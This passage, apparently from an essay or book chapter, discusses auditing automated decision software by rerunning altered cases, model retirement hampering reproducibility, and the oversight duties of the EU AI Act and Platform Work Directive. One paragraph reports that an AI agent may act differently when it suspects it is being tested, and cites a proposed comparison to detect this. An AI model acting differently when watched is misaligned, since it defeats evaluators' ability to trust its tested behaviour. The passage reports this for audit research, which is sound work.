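Every safeguard described so far adds to the cost of using software, and human gatekeepers mostly work without them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software could make unfair decisions easier to detect. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it herself. When software makes the decision, an auditor can change one detail of the application and run it again to see whether the decision changes.

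The permit office could run the test with the moved drainage plan on 500 old files overnight. Officers would need about 500 hours to judge both versions of every file, at half an hour per version. They would recognise many of the duplicates and might take more care because they knew someone was watching.

The argument holds only if the office has kept what the audit needs. To reconstruct last year's decisions, an auditor needs last year's model, instructions and data, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. Johnson and Naimi had this problem with CHI-Bench, which uses a particular AI model to play the patients in care management. The model's vendor retired it, so they had to substitute its successor and could no longer strictly compare the new results with the old ones. A customer can ask for a contract that keeps each version available for as long as people can challenge its decisions,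 though a vendor will probably charge for this.

Rerunning files shows how the software treats a difference, but not whether its decisions were right. To judge that, an auditor also needs outcomes, including those of a sample of rejected cases, which Barcelona Activa's records lacked.

An agent may also behave differently when its instructions suggest it is being tested. Reid and colleagues propose comparing how the agent performs the same task with and without a statement that it is being evaluated. Human gatekeepers also change their behaviour when observed, but a company can't make the same comparison with them because they would remember the first trial.

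Even a thorough audit of the software leaves out the people who act on its output. If officers approve nearly everything marked "ready", the office needs to audit the labels and the officers' approvals together. Someone must also have the right to inspect the system. The Home Office has kept details of its immigration tool's rules from the public, and a program may be harder to question than a clerk if its owner won't disclose how it works.

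### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will give outsiders some of this leverage. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting CVs, managing workers and deciding access to essential services, such as credit, as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on them, reject or reverse their output, and stop them.

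These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards to help companies comply. By October they had published one of these standards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duty itself is unchanged, and that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gained the EU time.

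Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, suits cases where a reviewer receives a recommendation. It does less about filtering, because she can't reverse a result she never receives, and it doesn't specifically require anyone to read a sample of rejected cases. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment and don't profile people. A system that handles permits for café roofs is probably not on the high-risk list.

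The EU's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with coordination, though only for companies such as ride-hailing and delivery services that organise work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that assign their jobs or affect their pay. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain important decisions and to review them, and it must answer a review request within two weeks.

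The directive also protects the people who oversee the software. They need the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Poland's job-centre counsellors had no such assurance, and feared trouble from their supervisors if they changed a profile.

A person can review the closing of an account because it is a single event, but a courier whose app gradually offers him shorter and worse-paid trips may never receive a decision to challenge. The directive addresses this by requiring platforms to evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, at least every two years and with the participation of workers' representatives. An evaluation could reveal such a pattern if the platform has recorded the trips it offered each courier as well as the ones he delivered.
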